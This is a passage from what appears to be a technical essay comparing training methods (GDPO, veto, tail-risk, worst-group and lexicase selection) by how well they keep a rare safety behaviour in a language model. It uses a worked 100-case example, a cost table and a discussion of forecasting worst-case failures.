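GDPO works like GRPO here because each case has only one reward. With large groups of responses, a case that the model gets right with probability $p$ has a pull of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, compared with $p(1-p)$ for plain expected reward. At $p = 0.01$, the pull is about ten times as strong. The table uses the score that produces this pull, $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which ranges from 0 to 3.14. The normalization helps the model learn the rare behaviour, but X still scores higher. Adding a separate safety reward barely changes this. All responses to the ordinary cases are safe, so the reward has no effect there.

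Taking the worst responses to each case, as risk-averse RLHF does, favours X even more clearly than the plain average does, because X is more reliable on the 99 ordinary cases. Taking the worst cases instead favours Y, but only if the tail has fewer than 24 cases. The same limit applies to the group that contains case 100.

Suppose instead that case 100 is a harmless question wrongly labelled "refuse". The scores stay the same, so every method chooses the same model as before, but Y is now the worse model because it refuses a harmless question and makes five times as many errors on everything else. The same methods that preserved the rare safety behaviour now learn the labelling mistake, and most of worst-group training could go toward fitting it.

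Lexicase selection also keeps the mistake, but only in a minority of the population. It picks X 99 times out of 100, so a reviewer who discovers the wrong label can discard Y and continue from X. This advantage depends on a large population. With 20 selections per round, Y has an 82% chance of disappearing in the first round, whether its label is right or wrong.

The methods also differ in what a developer has to provide and pay for.

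| Method | Needed in advance | Extra computation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | A separate score and weight for each goal | Almost none | One model |
| Veto | A reliable test for violations | One more judgement per dialogue | One model |
| Tail risk | The size of the tail, or a range of sizes | More responses to observe the tail | One model |
| Worst group | Groups, or a rule for forming them | Almost none with few groups | One model |
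| Lexicase selection | The cases | Many candidates, each scored on every case | A population, then a separate choice |

None of these methods covers prompts that are missing from training. Schwarzer and Niekum tried to predict failures on such prompts from how close a model comes to failing on the prompts it does see. On real user prompts marked as toxic, an existing forecasting method underestimated the worst risk for all eleven language models they tested. Training a model to make these forecasts accurate reduced forecast error much more than training it directly for low risk. In a game where a model had to protect a password, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for direct training.

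### Whether lexicase selection is still needed

For dangers a developer already knows about, these methods seem to leave little need for lexicase selection. For example, the developer can write several hundred prompts about medical emergencies, treat them as a group, track the group's worst results and veto dangerous responses. This produces one model with close to the normal amount of compute, and researchers have tested most of these steps on models with up to 9 billion parameters. Lexicase selection has had no comparable test, and it was much slower than ordinary training even on small image classifiers.

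The main reply is that all these methods require the developer to decide in advance what matters, by choosing the weights, the size of the tail, the groups or the definition of a violation. A poor choice can lose the behaviour without warning. In the comparison above, moving case 100 from its own group to a group of 50 changed the outcome from Y to X. Lexicase selection would sometimes consider case 100 first, even if nobody had noticed that it was special.

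This is an advantage, but a limited one. Somebody still has to write the case, and the number of cases about each topic acts as that topic's weight. The developer also has to set the same priorities later, when choosing one model at the end, but with the candidates available to compare. Training a single model can also postpone some decisions, as the adjustable level of caution shows, though that setting controls only how much bad outcomes count and can't single out a particular danger.

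The reply is strongest when a developer has thousands of cases and doesn't know which of them conflict. A worst-group method would then have to use groups that may mix conflicting cases together, or single cases whose scores are mostly noise. By testing a small population of prompts or adapters, the developer could find the cases that no candidate handles together with the rest. After checking the labels on those cases, the developer could put them in their own group and train the full model with ordinary gradient training.
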